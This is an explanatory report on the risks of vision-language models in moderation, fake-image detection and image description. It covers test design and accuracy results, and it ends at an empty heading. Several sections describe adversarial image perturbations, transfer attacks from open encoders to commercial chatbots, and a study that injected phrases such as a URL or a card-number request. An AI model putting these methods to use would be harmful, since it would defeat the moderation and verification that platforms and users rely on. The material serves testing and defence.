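# Risks of using vision-language models to moderate content and check whether images are real

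## What these models are asked to judge, and how small image changes can mislead them

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and a question in words and answers in words. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok work this way when a user uploads a photograph and asks what it shows. Developers built these models for general use, but people and companies now rely on them for narrower tasks, such as judging whether a picture is a real photograph, deciding whether it breaks a platform's rules, and describing it to someone who cannot see it. The models make ordinary mistakes at all three tasks, and someone can also cause mistakes deliberately by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

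### The three jobs

An authenticity verdict is a model's answer to whether an image is a real photograph or has been generated or edited. Users of the social network X can publicly ask for one by tagging Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X from March to May 2025 and found that 17.8% of the prompts asked it to verify something, in words such as "Is this real?" In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, a rival bot on X, from February to September 2025. Both counts include claims that don't involve images. By March 2026, tens of thousands of X users a day were asking Grok to check something, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Who gets Grokked the most?*.

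In September 2026, a doctored photograph of a White House state dinner, in which Musk seemed to balance cutlery on a finger, spread on X. Novak (2026), in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*, asked four chatbots whether it was real. ChatGPT and Gemini identified it as fake, Microsoft's Copilot said there was too little evidence to decide, and Grok replied, "Yes, I'm sure it's real." Grok explained that the people, the clothes and the room all matched the documented event. They did match, because whoever made the fake had altered a genuine Getty photograph. One reporter's test of one picture can't show how often these chatbots make errors.

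A deployed chatbot may also search the web before it answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) tracks how often Grok's replies cited Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation, around the war that began with the US and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. The count rose from three on the day before the attack to 214 two days later, and reached 560 by the ceasefire in April. When a chatbot draws on a fact-check, its correct verdict may come entirely from a person who had already checked the picture, so it shows little about what the model can detect from the image alone.

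Content review, the second job, means deciding whether an image or video breaks a platform's written rules. Automated review is much older than VLMs. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), a short history written for EFF, a US digital-rights group, begins with spam filters and lists of banned words. Next came hash matching, which reduces a known illegal image to a short code and looks for that code among new uploads, so it finds copies of images someone has already judged. In 2017 Facebook announced that it was using AI to identify and remove violent extremist posts. A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content the company removed, AI flagged 99% before any human saw it. Because that figure is a share of removed content, it doesn't show how much the AI missed or how much it flagged wrongly. In 2020 the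 pandemic sent human moderators home while social media use surged, and platforms relied more on automation. EFF asked at the time that the change be temporary, but it lasted.

Automated moderation now operates on a very large scale. In *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), most of them at TikTok, cite a disclosure of roughly 112 million removals in six months, 93.8% of them without human review. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta has spent 2026 replacing human reviewers with AI systems.

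ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes one such system in *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A VLM first writes a caption for each video, meant to include details relevant to the rules. A filter combines the caption with on-screen text, the title and other signals, and scores the video against each policy. High-scoring videos go to a smaller VLM, which processes the frames again and outputs "Approve" or "Violation" with the rule in question. A further version retrieves the three most similar cases from about 100,000 past violations and adds them to the prompt before deciding.

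The company says this replaced more than 1,000 single-policy models and costs about $180 per million videos, whereas commercial VLMs would cost over $3,000. Commercial models' safety training also led them to refuse some of the violating videos, 12.9% in one comparison, and a refusal leaves the moderation system with an empty caption.

The third job is image description. In 2023, Be My Eyes, an app for blind and low-vision people, added descriptions written by an OpenAI model. The user takes a picture, gets a description and can ask follow-up questions. This job differs from the other two because a blind user often has no way to compare the text with the picture. Content review at ByteDance also relies on image descriptions, so a detail missing from the description may never reach the filter.

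### How a VLM gets from pixels to an answer

A VLM has two main parts, an image encoder and a language model, with a small connecting piece between them. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, write the whole process, in slightly different symbols, as

*Y* = *M*( *E*text[*q*], *E*image[*I*] )

where *I* is the image, *q* is the question, the two *E*s are encoders that turn each of them into numbers, *M* is the model that combines the numbers, and *Y* is the answer.

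In a common design, the encoder cuts the image's grid of pixels into small squares and converts each square into a long list of numbers that summarises its contents, such as fur, an edge or part of a letter. Developers train encoders on very large collections of pictures with captions. OpenAI trained CLIP, a widely used encoder, to make each picture's numbers similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. The connecting piece, a projector, then translates the lists into the format that the language model uses for words, so the model receives the picture as a series of extra "words" alongside the question. ByteDance's system follows this layout but uses frames taken at even intervals from a video instead of a single image.

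The language model writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the picture, the question and whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × … × P(last token, given all the earlier ones)

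with every term depending on the picture and the question too.

The language model's only access to the picture is through the encoder's numbers. If the encoder turns a photograph of one thing into numbers typical of another, the language model will write a fluent, sensible answer about the other thing. It generates a phrase like "I'm sure" token by token, like the rest of the reply, without a separate measurement of certainty. Developers did not design most of these models for forensic work. Vice and colleagues point out that people use them to detect misinformation and fakes even though they were not explicitly optimised for it, and that a human-sounding explanation may lead users to overrate them.

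### General models, guard models and detectors

A general VLM will attempt any question. A guard model is narrower: its developers trained it to label content as safe or unsafe under a written list of rules. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a recent one, small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Shieldstral takes instructions about context and strictness, one yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the image or text to judge. It writes no explanation. The software reads off the model's raw scores for the tokens "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1:

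score = e^(yes) / ( e^(yes) + e^(no) )

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give a final score of 0.88. The operator chooses the threshold, so a platform that blocks everything above 0.5 will block this image, while one with a threshold of 0.9 will allow it. Most guard models have their categories of harm fixed in training and must be retrained to apply a new rule, whereas an operator using Shieldstral can apply one by rewriting the question.

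A general VLM can do a guard model's work if given the rules. Gummadi, Weber and Dash (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* on 4,000 hand-labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, guiding the models with either the written policy or examples of past decisions. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged posts that broke the rules with the share of rule-breaking posts that were flagged. On randomly chosen posts, the best models reached 0.60, far above the 0.22 of Bluesky's deployed system, but a score of 0.60 still means many wrong decisions.

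A purpose-built deepfake detector takes an image without a question and outputs a score for how likely the image is to be real or generated. It is designed to find traces that generation leaves in the pixels. For instance, an older family of image generators distorted the finest patterns in pictures when enlarging them, and detectors learned to pick up the distortion. Vice and colleagues note that detectors tuned to those traces often fail on images from diffusion models, the newer kind of generator. One later method has a diffusion model rebuild the picture and measures how much the result differs from the original, because diffusion models reproduce generated pictures more closely than they reproduce photographs.

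The detectors people find through a search engine can be poor. In December, Novak (2026), in *That’s Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, tried ZeroGPT, one of the top results, on viral pictures of Donald Trump on a golf course. It rated them "93% real", and a second tool also rated them real, with "high" confidence. The pictures carried an invisible watermark showing that they came from OpenAI's tools.

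### Two kinds of error

Content moderation and authenticity checks can each produce false positives and false negatives. The two terms are easy to mix up in authenticity checks, where "positive" means the image is fake.

| Job | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity verdict | The model calls a real image fake | The model calls a fake image real |
| Content review | The model flags a harmless image | The model passes a harmful image |
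| Image description | The text contains a detail that the picture lacks | The text omits a detail that the picture contains |

ByteDance calls the content review errors "overkill" and "leakage". To check captions, Yang and colleagues split a human-checked description of each video into small, separate events. They count how many of these events the caption covers, which reveals omissions, and how many of the caption's events the description supports, which reveals inventions.

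Reducing missed violations tends to increase wrong flags, and vice versa. In ByteDance's simulated tests, the lookup of past cases raised the share of otherwise missed violations that the system caught from 51.1% to 53.6%, but lowered the share of the system's violation decisions that were correct from 85.4% to 78.3%. A better model can reduce both errors. The company reports that, also in simulation, its new system as a whole cut leakage, weighted by views, from 0.255% to 0.146% and overkill from 35.4% to 22.3%.

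Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has recorded chatbots accepting fake images as real and calling real ones fake. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were checking, just before publishing their findings, and logged 39 major errors in five months. Most of the models they asked accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published a correction. The list has many more fakes accepted as real than real images called fake. This may be mostly because fact-checkers tend to look into claims they suspect are false, which gave the chatbots few chances to make the second mistake.

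OpenAI objected that the questions linked to social media posts instead of including the image files, and Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI's objection affects how the results should be interpreted, because a chatbot that gets only a link may never have processed the picture.

Some errors fit neither column of the table. A user on X asked Grok about a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza, and Grok answered that it showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. The German broadcaster DW found this to be false. Grok had given a real photograph the wrong place and date, though it had not called the image generated or altered, and many users then dismissed the picture as a lie. "Is this real?" can mean "did a camera take this?" or "does this show what the post claims?", and a system may do well on one question but badly on the other.

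### Perturbations, budgets and spatial frequency

A perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, chosen to alter a model's answer. The images discussed so far have not been modified for this purpose.

A digital image normally stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each from 0 (dark) to 255 (full brightness). The perturbation budget is the largest change that a tester or attacker may make to any of these numbers. A budget of 8 steps, written 8/255, allows a change of up to about 3% of the brightness range, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Few people would notice changes this small in a photograph with some natural texture.

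The budget limits how far each number can move, but not how many can move. An image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose a simplified model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and bases its verdict on the total. The weights all have the same size *w*, but some are positive and some negative. If each of the *n* numbers moves by 8 in whichever direction raises the total, the total rises by 8*wn*. If each moves by 8 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is only 8*w*√*n*. The chosen change is therefore √*n* times as strong as the random one, or about 388 times for this image. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the calculation explains why a model that gives the same answers despite camera noise can fail against a deliberate change of the same size, and why testing with random noise cannot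 replace testing with an attacker.

Image changes also differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across an image. In a photograph of a brick house, a sky that fades from pale to dark blue is low frequency because its brightness changes slowly over a wide area. The grain of the bricks is high frequency, and the windows and door are in between. Frosted glass removes the high frequencies first, so the house is still visible through it but the grain is not. People often miss small high-frequency changes, but some image models rely heavily on fine texture. Vice and colleagues altered high frequencies to shift models' verdicts on whether images were real or fake, and middle frequencies to make captions worse.

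### A short history of adversarial examples

Researchers call an image with a misleading perturbation an adversarial example, an idea that predates today's chatbots. Szegedy and colleagues first showed that changes too small to notice could make an accurate image classifier fail. Later work attributed this to the roughly linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many small changes add up, as in the calculation above, and built standard attacks on that explanation. In well-known demonstrations from those years, a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon, or a cat as guacamole. Critics asked what harm such errors caused. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, largely accept that criticism for those years, because somebody who wanted to fool a vision system could usually put a sticker on the object without hiding the change. They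 argue that VLMs have changed this because people now act on what the model writes, and an invisible change gives them no hint that the answer doesn't match the picture they see.

### What an attacker needs

With white-box access, an attacker can inspect a model's internals and calculate which way to change each pixel's value. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and see the outputs, which is enough for some purposes. Vice and colleagues used only outputs, trying candidate changes and keeping those that moved the output in the direction they wanted. Anyone who uploads pictures to a platform has a crude form of black-box access to its content review, because they can see whether each post stays up or comes down.

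An attacker may not need to experiment on the target model, because a perturbation made against one model can also mislead another. This is called transfer. Zhang and colleagues made perturbations against publicly available CLIP encoders, to which they had white-box access. The resulting images also misled production models whose internals the researchers did not know, including then-current versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers deliberately used an old, basic technique to establish a minimum for what attackers can do.

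Images designed to make a model break its rules or follow hidden instructions do not transfer reliably from one model to another. Images that make a model misrecognise what they show transfer much more consistently, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to low-level visual features that different encoders share. Encoders trained on similar pictures and captions plausibly learn similar features and so have similar weaknesses. Developers also build new models on existing encoders without changing them. ByteDance, for example, trained its captioning model in three stages, adjusting the projector and later the language model but never the image encoder. Two products with different names and language models may therefore use the same encoder or closely related ones, so a second chatbot's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

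Safety training does not help here. It teaches a model to refuse bad requests and answer honestly, and a model misled in this way still answers honestly about the picture it perceives. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can make a model perceive any picture. Even this attacker cannot get a chatbot with access to current news to answer "who died today?" with the name of a living billionaire, because no picture would make that the honest answer. An attacker who also controls the question can do more. For example, the attacker could post an image of a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, altered so that the model perceives Elon Musk's face instead, and ask only "who is it?" The model answers "Elon Musk", and readers of the thread wrongly conclude that he has died.

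## Designing a test before deployment

Anyone deploying a VLM needs to know how often it will be wrong on the pictures it will receive, and how much worse it does when someone alters them. Testing begins with unaltered images, because a tester who starts with adversarial ones can't separate the effect of the attack from mistakes the model would have made anyway. Each stage also needs a control, meaning a comparison that rules out a more ordinary explanation of the result.

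| Stage | What the tester does | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision | Writes down the question, the possible answers and what follows from each | Reword the question |
| 2. Images | Collects pictures like those the model will meet | Ask the question without the picture |
| 3. Untouched images | Counts false positives and false negatives | Send the same image several times |
| 4. Ordinary changes | Compresses, resizes or brightens the images | Send the untouched image as many times as the altered ones |
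| 5. Chosen perturbations | Adds small changes designed to mislead | Add random noise of the same size |

### The decision and the images

A test should reflect how the model's verdict will be used. A newsroom that uses the verdict to pick pictures for closer checking can tolerate many false positives, but a platform that labels users' photographs "fake" can't. Before seeing any results, the tester should decide on the prompt, the model version, the score threshold and how to count a refusal or an "I can't tell". Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to choose whichever rule makes the model look best.

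Repeating a test with reworded prompts shows whether a good result depends on one particular wording. Gummadi and colleagues gave two models the same Bluesky policy in increasing detail, and the models' decisions stayed the same throughout for 95% and 96% of randomly chosen posts, respectively. This is only partly reassuring, because most random posts presumably break no rule, so the few decisions that changed could be a large share of those on posts that might break one.

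The test images should match the intended use. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, had people and four VLMs judge images from a set of 1,400 made for that purpose, and both groups used the same answer form. A platform should test with images that its own upload software has resized and compressed, because the model will receive them in that state. The correct labels have to come from a source other than the model, such as the photographer's original file.

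Asking the questions without the pictures shows whether a model can pass a test by guessing from the text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, did this with nine open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 percentage points on one benchmark but only 11.9 on the other, so the second is a much weaker measure of how well the models use images.

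### Errors on untouched images

Some models fail even without an attack. When Vice and colleagues showed unaltered images to BLIP-2, an older open VLM, its smaller version rated most generated pictures as real, often more confidently than it rated real photographs. The larger version's ratings stayed around the middle of the scale. A model that always answered "real" would never change its answer under attack. Similarly, a model like BLIP-2 could look sturdy in the later stages of testing simply because it gives few correct verdicts for an attacker to overturn.

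Repeated queries serve as the control, because the same model can give different answers to the same image and prompt. Operators can make a model always pick the most probable token by setting its "temperature", which governs how randomly it picks each token, to zero. In principle the answer should then never vary, but on hosted services it often does, because the provider processes many customers' requests together and the mix of requests slightly alters the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an experiment by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. With software that removed the effect of the mix, all 1,000 answers matched.

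Results can vary enough between repeated runs to hide a difference between models. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the same 43 video clips five times at temperature zero, and its accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 76.7%, a difference of three clips. Accuracy can understate how often labels change, because a clip that goes from right to wrong can cancel out one that goes from wrong to right. With a newer Gemini model, between 16% and 37% of the clips changed label at least once across repeated runs, depending on the set-up.

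Authenticity verdicts vary by chance too. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that 11.4% of GPT-5.5's verdicts changed at least once over six passes that differed only in the practice examples shown beforehand. With identical prompts, 9.1% changed, so the different examples seem to explain little of the variation.

### Ordinary changes and the flip rate

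Platforms compress pictures, users take screenshots of them, and phones brighten them. None of these people is trying to fool a model, but the changes can still alter its answers. The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of correct answers that become wrong:

flip rate = (images the model got right before the change and wrong after it) / (images it got right before)

A fall in accuracy understates how many answers changed, because some wrong answers become right. Saxena and colleagues call a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and a change from wrong to right a helpful flip. Under mild changes to one benchmark, harmful flips affected 1.8% of all questions and helpful flips 1.1%, so accuracy fell by only 0.7 points although nearly 3% of answers flipped. Flip rates also need a stated denominator. The same paper gives two flip rates for one model under the same enlargement, 36.3%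 and 32.4%. The gap is roughly what one would expect if the first were a share of correct answers and the second a share of all questions.

How bad an image change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's accuracy. On the same benchmark, heavy JPEG compression made Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, get 1.6% of its previously correct answers wrong. A mild "glass blur", which shuffles nearby pixels, did the same to 11.7%. For several models, mild glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur, which a test using only the harshest setting of each change would miss.

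Results from one task may not hold for another. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) found that switching between JPEG quality settings that people can hardly tell apart reshuffled the ranking of models on a depth-judgment task, but swapped only one pair of models on a broader benchmark. A tester therefore can't assume that a compression result from general question answering applies to authenticity verdicts, which may depend on the fine texture that compression removes.

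Frontier models also flip. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, slightly brightened or darkened pictures from a set of science questions and found changed answers on 9.6% of them for GPT-5.5 and 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These are not flip rates in the sense above, because they count any departure from the model's first answer, right or wrong. Each picture also had up to 15 altered versions, and so up to 15 chances to flip. If a hosted model changed its answer by pure chance on just 0.7% of queries, 15 queries would catch at least one change on about 10% of pictures:

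1 − 0.993^15 ≈ 0.10

Jung and colleagues report repeating identical queries only for the open models they ran themselves, and the answers never changed between repeats. Without the same check on the two hosted models, nobody can tell how much of the effect in those models is due to chance. Sending each unaltered picture to them 15 times would have shown this.

### Chosen perturbations beside random noise

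In the last stage, the tester adds perturbations designed to mislead the model, then tests each image again with random noise of the same size. If both flip 20% of the answers, the model is fragile, but the result is no evidence that designed perturbations do more harm than random noise. If the designed perturbation flips 20% and the noise 1%, most of the flipped answers are due to the perturbation's design. Small random noise usually has very little effect. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, noise of typically about 5 steps out of 255 changed average accuracy on one benchmark by at most 0.2 points.

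The noise has to match the perturbation's spatial frequencies as well as its size. Random noise is mostly fine grain, which compression or resizing may remove while leaving a smoother perturbation intact. A perturbation at low or middle frequencies should therefore be compared with random noise filtered to the same frequencies. Both versions of the image should also pass through the same upload software before reaching the model.

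A perturbation can make an answer wrong without producing the answer the attacker wanted. Targeted success means that the attacker's chosen answer appears for the perturbed image but did not appear for the untouched one. The commonly reported "attack success rate" can refer to the rate of wrong answers or the rate of targeted success.

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured separately whether altered images changed a model's answers and whether they made a chosen phrase appear in them. They made perturbations for seven target phrases, including "visit www.example.com" and "tell me your card number", and added them to seven images (three photographs and four documents or screenshots), changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Four small open VLMs then answered harmless questions, such as "Describe this image", about the clean and altered versions, producing 6,615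 pairs of answers. A program measured how much the wording differed within each pair, and another AI model judged whether the meaning had changed substantially and whether anything related to the target phrase had appeared.

| Outcome | All four models | Without BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording clearly changed (disruption) | 66.4% | about 99.5% |
| Meaning changed substantially (disruption) | 46.6% | about 70% |
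| Any content related to the target (injection) | 0.756% (50 pairs) | about 1.1% |
| The target phrase itself (injection) | 0.030% (2 pairs) | about 0.05% |

The right-hand column is calculated here from the published counts. It leaves out BLIP-2, which supplied a third of the pairs and whose output never changed. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's design filters the perturbation out. A simpler explanation, found in their appendix, is that BLIP-2 repeated the question back for both versions of the picture. Its 0% is not evidence of robustness, because it gave no answers that the perturbation could have changed.

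The rare injections mostly needed a picture that already contained something similar. One model was asked to extract the text from a screenshot of computer code. It listed the code correctly from the clean version, but described what looked like a web browser and gave the attacker's web address when shown the altered one. Another model described a shipping bill as a payment receipt with an account number and a bank name, though its output never included the phrase about a card number.

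The gap between disruption and injection is far too wide to be an artifact of scoring, but the disruption figures are harder to interpret. Liu and Lao report no random-noise control, and the wording of long free-text answers changes easily. For one model, the wording changed in every pair according to the program, while the meaning changed substantially in 56% according to the AI judge. An answer also counts as disrupted if it differs from the earlier one, whether or not the earlier one was correct. Liu and Lao checked the judge against a "human labeller" that was actually an AI model, Claude.

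The right measure of an attack's success depends on what the model's answer is used for. A description of the wrong scene is harmful to a blind user even if it doesn't contain a phrase the attacker chose. When a model can give only two answers, any attack that changes a correct answer produces the one the attacker wanted, such as "approve" instead of "violation". The low injection rate in *VisInject* is therefore weak evidence that a platform's yes-or-no model is safe.

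### Checking that people don't notice

Liu and Lao call an altered screenshot perceptually indistinguishable from the original, but they report no test of this with people. When they uploaded an altered screenshot to ChatGPT, its reply mentioned distortion in the picture.

A tester can check whether people notice an alteration by showing volunteers the original and altered images side by side, in random order and at the size users will see, and asking which one was changed. People who can't tell will be right about half the time, so in 100 independent judgements a score between roughly 40 and 60 is consistent with guessing. This is a strict test, since real users rarely have the original for comparison. A second group can look at single images, some altered and some not, and say whether anything seems wrong. If people notice the change side by side but not in a single image, it could still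 deceive someone scrolling past. The tester should report results for each image, because an average can hide a few in which the change is obvious.

A pixel budget only roughly approximates this. It treats every part of a picture alike, but a speckle of 8 steps that disappears in gravel may be obvious in a clear sky. *VIP* (2025), a study of perturbations that hide visual information from VLMs, found that changes made with no fixed budget scored better on image quality than changes held to a fifth of the brightness range. It attributes this to texture, since noise shows most in uniform areas. A budget also excludes changes that nobody would mind. The brightness shifts that Jung and colleagues used move a mid-grey pixel by well over 8 steps, but the result looks like a photo taken with a different camera setting.

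### How many images

Suppose a model makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

At a 1% failure rate, a platform that reviews a million images a day makes 10,000 mistakes a day. If a test finds no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

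Each error rate has to be measured on images where that error can occur. Missed violations can occur only on harmful images, so if 1% of uploads are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains about three useful images. A model that catches all three could still miss 63% of harmful images overall. The tester needs 300 harmful images to show that the miss rate is at most 1%, and another 300 harmless ones to do the same for false alarms. For a flip rate, the relevant count is the number of images the model initially got right.

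A large test set can contain few independent examples. The 6,615 pairs in *VisInject* come from only seven pictures, so they are much stronger evidence about those seven than about pictures in general. Repeating queries doesn't add images either. *BELLS-O* (2026), an evaluation of systems that moderate text, ran OpenAI's moderation tool five times on the same prompts and found that its detection rate of 74.1% varied by only about 0.1 percentage points. The limited set of prompts created far more uncertainty, with a range of 71.4% to 76.6%.

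This arithmetic doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. It holds only if future images resemble the test images and aren't chosen to exploit the model's errors, whereas an attacker looks for failures and reuses them. Suppose 1% of possible perturbations would get a banned picture approved. By the same calculation as before, someone who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. Real attackers do better than random, because they learn from each attempt and can design the attack around a known defence. To find out what such attackers can do, the tester has to give skilled people a goal, a stated level of access and a limit on time or queries, and then report how much effort it took them to succeed. If they fail, the result applies only to those people within that limit and can't be converted into a failure rate for other attackers.

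## Measuring how well models spot generated images that nobody has tampered with

VLM accuracy on untampered images and videos ranges from about 93% for one model judging portraits to under 10% for two chatbots judging short videos. An attacker has little need to perturb a fake video to get it past those two chatbots. Most of the variation comes from differences in the images or videos, the question asked, the model version and whether the system searches the web, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without those details.

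### Portraits, where the best models now beat people

The strongest results come from *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, published in August 2026. Its researchers gave 19 models the task that 1,667 adults had done in an earlier study. They used 70 real portraits from Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of photographs. Two image generators, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, each described every portrait and generated a new one from the description, for a total of 140 fakes. The researchers set aside the 12 real and generated portraits of the four people who appeared in the practice examples. Each model first saw four labelled examples and then judged the other 198 images one at a time.

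Because the set contained twice as many fakes as real photographs, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of real photographs called real) + ½ × (share of generated portraits called generated)

The adults scored 85% on average, from 88.5% for those in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties. They were volunteers who found the test online, so they may have been better at it than the general public. In June 2026 the best of 14 models scored 87.1%, about the same as young adults. Four weeks later the researchers tested five new releases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%. Over five further passes with different practice examples, the two models averaged 92.1% and 91.9%.

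Some of that jump could come from newer models having trained on the pictures, and the researchers can't rule this out. The portraits have been on a public website since August 2025, and the data released from the human study shows which ones are fake. The task is also simple, with a single clear face in each picture.

### Leaning towards "real" or "fake"

Models with similar overall scores can make opposite mistakes, as the portrait results show.

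| Judge | Real photographs called real | Generated portraits called generated | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, all ages | 85.7% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 77.3% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.8% | 96.2% | 64.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.5% | 18.2% | 58.3% |

Claude Fable 5 identified every generated image but also labelled 15 of the 66 real photographs as generated. GPT-5.6 Sol made that mistake with only one real photograph, so it is much safer for labelling users' pictures.

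Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates how well a judge can tell two things apart from which answer the judge leans towards. Here the hit rate is the share of fakes called fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real photographs called fake. The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

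*c* = −½ × [ *z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate) ]

A larger *d′* means better discrimination. *c* is negative when answers lean towards "fake", positive when they lean towards "real", and zero when they lean neither way. A perfect hit rate would make *z* infinite, so the researchers add half an image to each count. With this correction, Claude Fable 5's hit rate is 99.6% and its false-alarm rate is 23.1%. The corresponding *z* values are 2.67 and −0.73, which give a *d′* of 3.41 and a *c* of −0.97. Adults in their twenties averaged a *d′* of 2.33 and a *c* near zero.

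Claude Fable 5 therefore separated real from fake much better than young adults did, but lost the advantage by calling too many pictures fake. Signal detection theory predicts a balanced accuracy of about 96% for a model with the same *d′* and no bias toward either answer. An operator might get closer to that by acting on a "fake" verdict only when the model states high confidence. The researchers didn't test this, and it would work only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

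### Pictures from newer generators

In October, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) reported much lower scores for portraits in *Beyond Generation*. They tested six models current in December 2025 on 50 real photographs and 350 fakes from seven generators, without giving the models labelled examples. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 78.8%, and the worst, ByteDance's Seed 1.6, averaged 56.8%. Guessing would score about 50%. The real photographs came from the same Flickr collection as in the August study, so they can't explain much of the gap. Although the paper came out later, its models are at least half a year older than GPT-5.6 Sol.

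Scores varied widely by generator even within this experiment, where the six models and the question stayed the same. The models averaged 80.6% on images from Flux.2 Pro but 50.4% on images from Gemini 3, no better than guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 65.8% on the Gemini 3 images. These scores appear to combine verdicts on real and generated images, and Salamon and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate, so 50.4% doesn't necessarily mean that the models caught half of Gemini 3's fakes. They could have caught fewer and been right about more of the real photographs.

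In a second experiment, each model saw one real and one generated portrait and had to pick the fake. GPT-5.2 improved slightly, to 82.5%, a gain small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 fell to 45.5%, and was right only 21.3% of the time when the fake came from Gemini 3. Guessing would be right about half the time, so Gemini 2.5 evidently could tell the pictures in those pairs apart, but it mistook the real photograph for the fake in almost four out of five.

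Models aren't reliably better at spotting images from their own company's generators. GPT-5.2 did better on images from Flux.2 Pro (87.9%) than on those from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 (72.1%). Across all pairings of model and generator, the difference between same-company pairings and the rest was small enough to be due to chance.

### What the stated confidence and reasons are worth

The phrase "but not their calibration" in the August portrait study's full title means that people balance the two answers better than models do. Calibration more often means how well stated confidence matches the share of correct answers, and the newest models did well by that measure. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its balanced accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. Several older models were very overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, stated an average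 confidence of 87.5% but scored 58.3%.

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated on average and still give little warning of a particular mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was only 8.5 points higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, which works out from the published figures to roughly 94% and 85%. A user who sees "85% sure" under a wrong verdict will probably believe the verdict.

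The explanations models give for their verdicts are even less useful as a check. In the portrait study, researchers sorted 3,738 one-sentence reasons by the features they mentioned. When a model described a generated portrait as too smooth, its accuracy was 24.4 points above the average for generated portraits, but when it said the same of a real photograph, its accuracy was 77.6 points below the average for real ones. Models mostly wrote "too smooth" when they had answered "fake" and "natural" when they had answered "real", regardless of which answer was correct. Nearly half of the human participants said they had relied on a feeling or intuition, but almost none of the models' reasons mentioned one.

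Salamon and colleagues are more positive about the models' reasons. One researcher read the explanations that six models gave for ten images and found no invented flaws, even where the verdict was wrong. They take this as a sign of genuine forensic reasoning. The larger analysis is more convincing. Real photographs also contain smooth skin and blurred backgrounds, so a reason can describe the picture accurately without being evidence that it is fake, and a moderator can't check the verdict just by reading a plausible explanation.

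### Screenshots, documents and different languages

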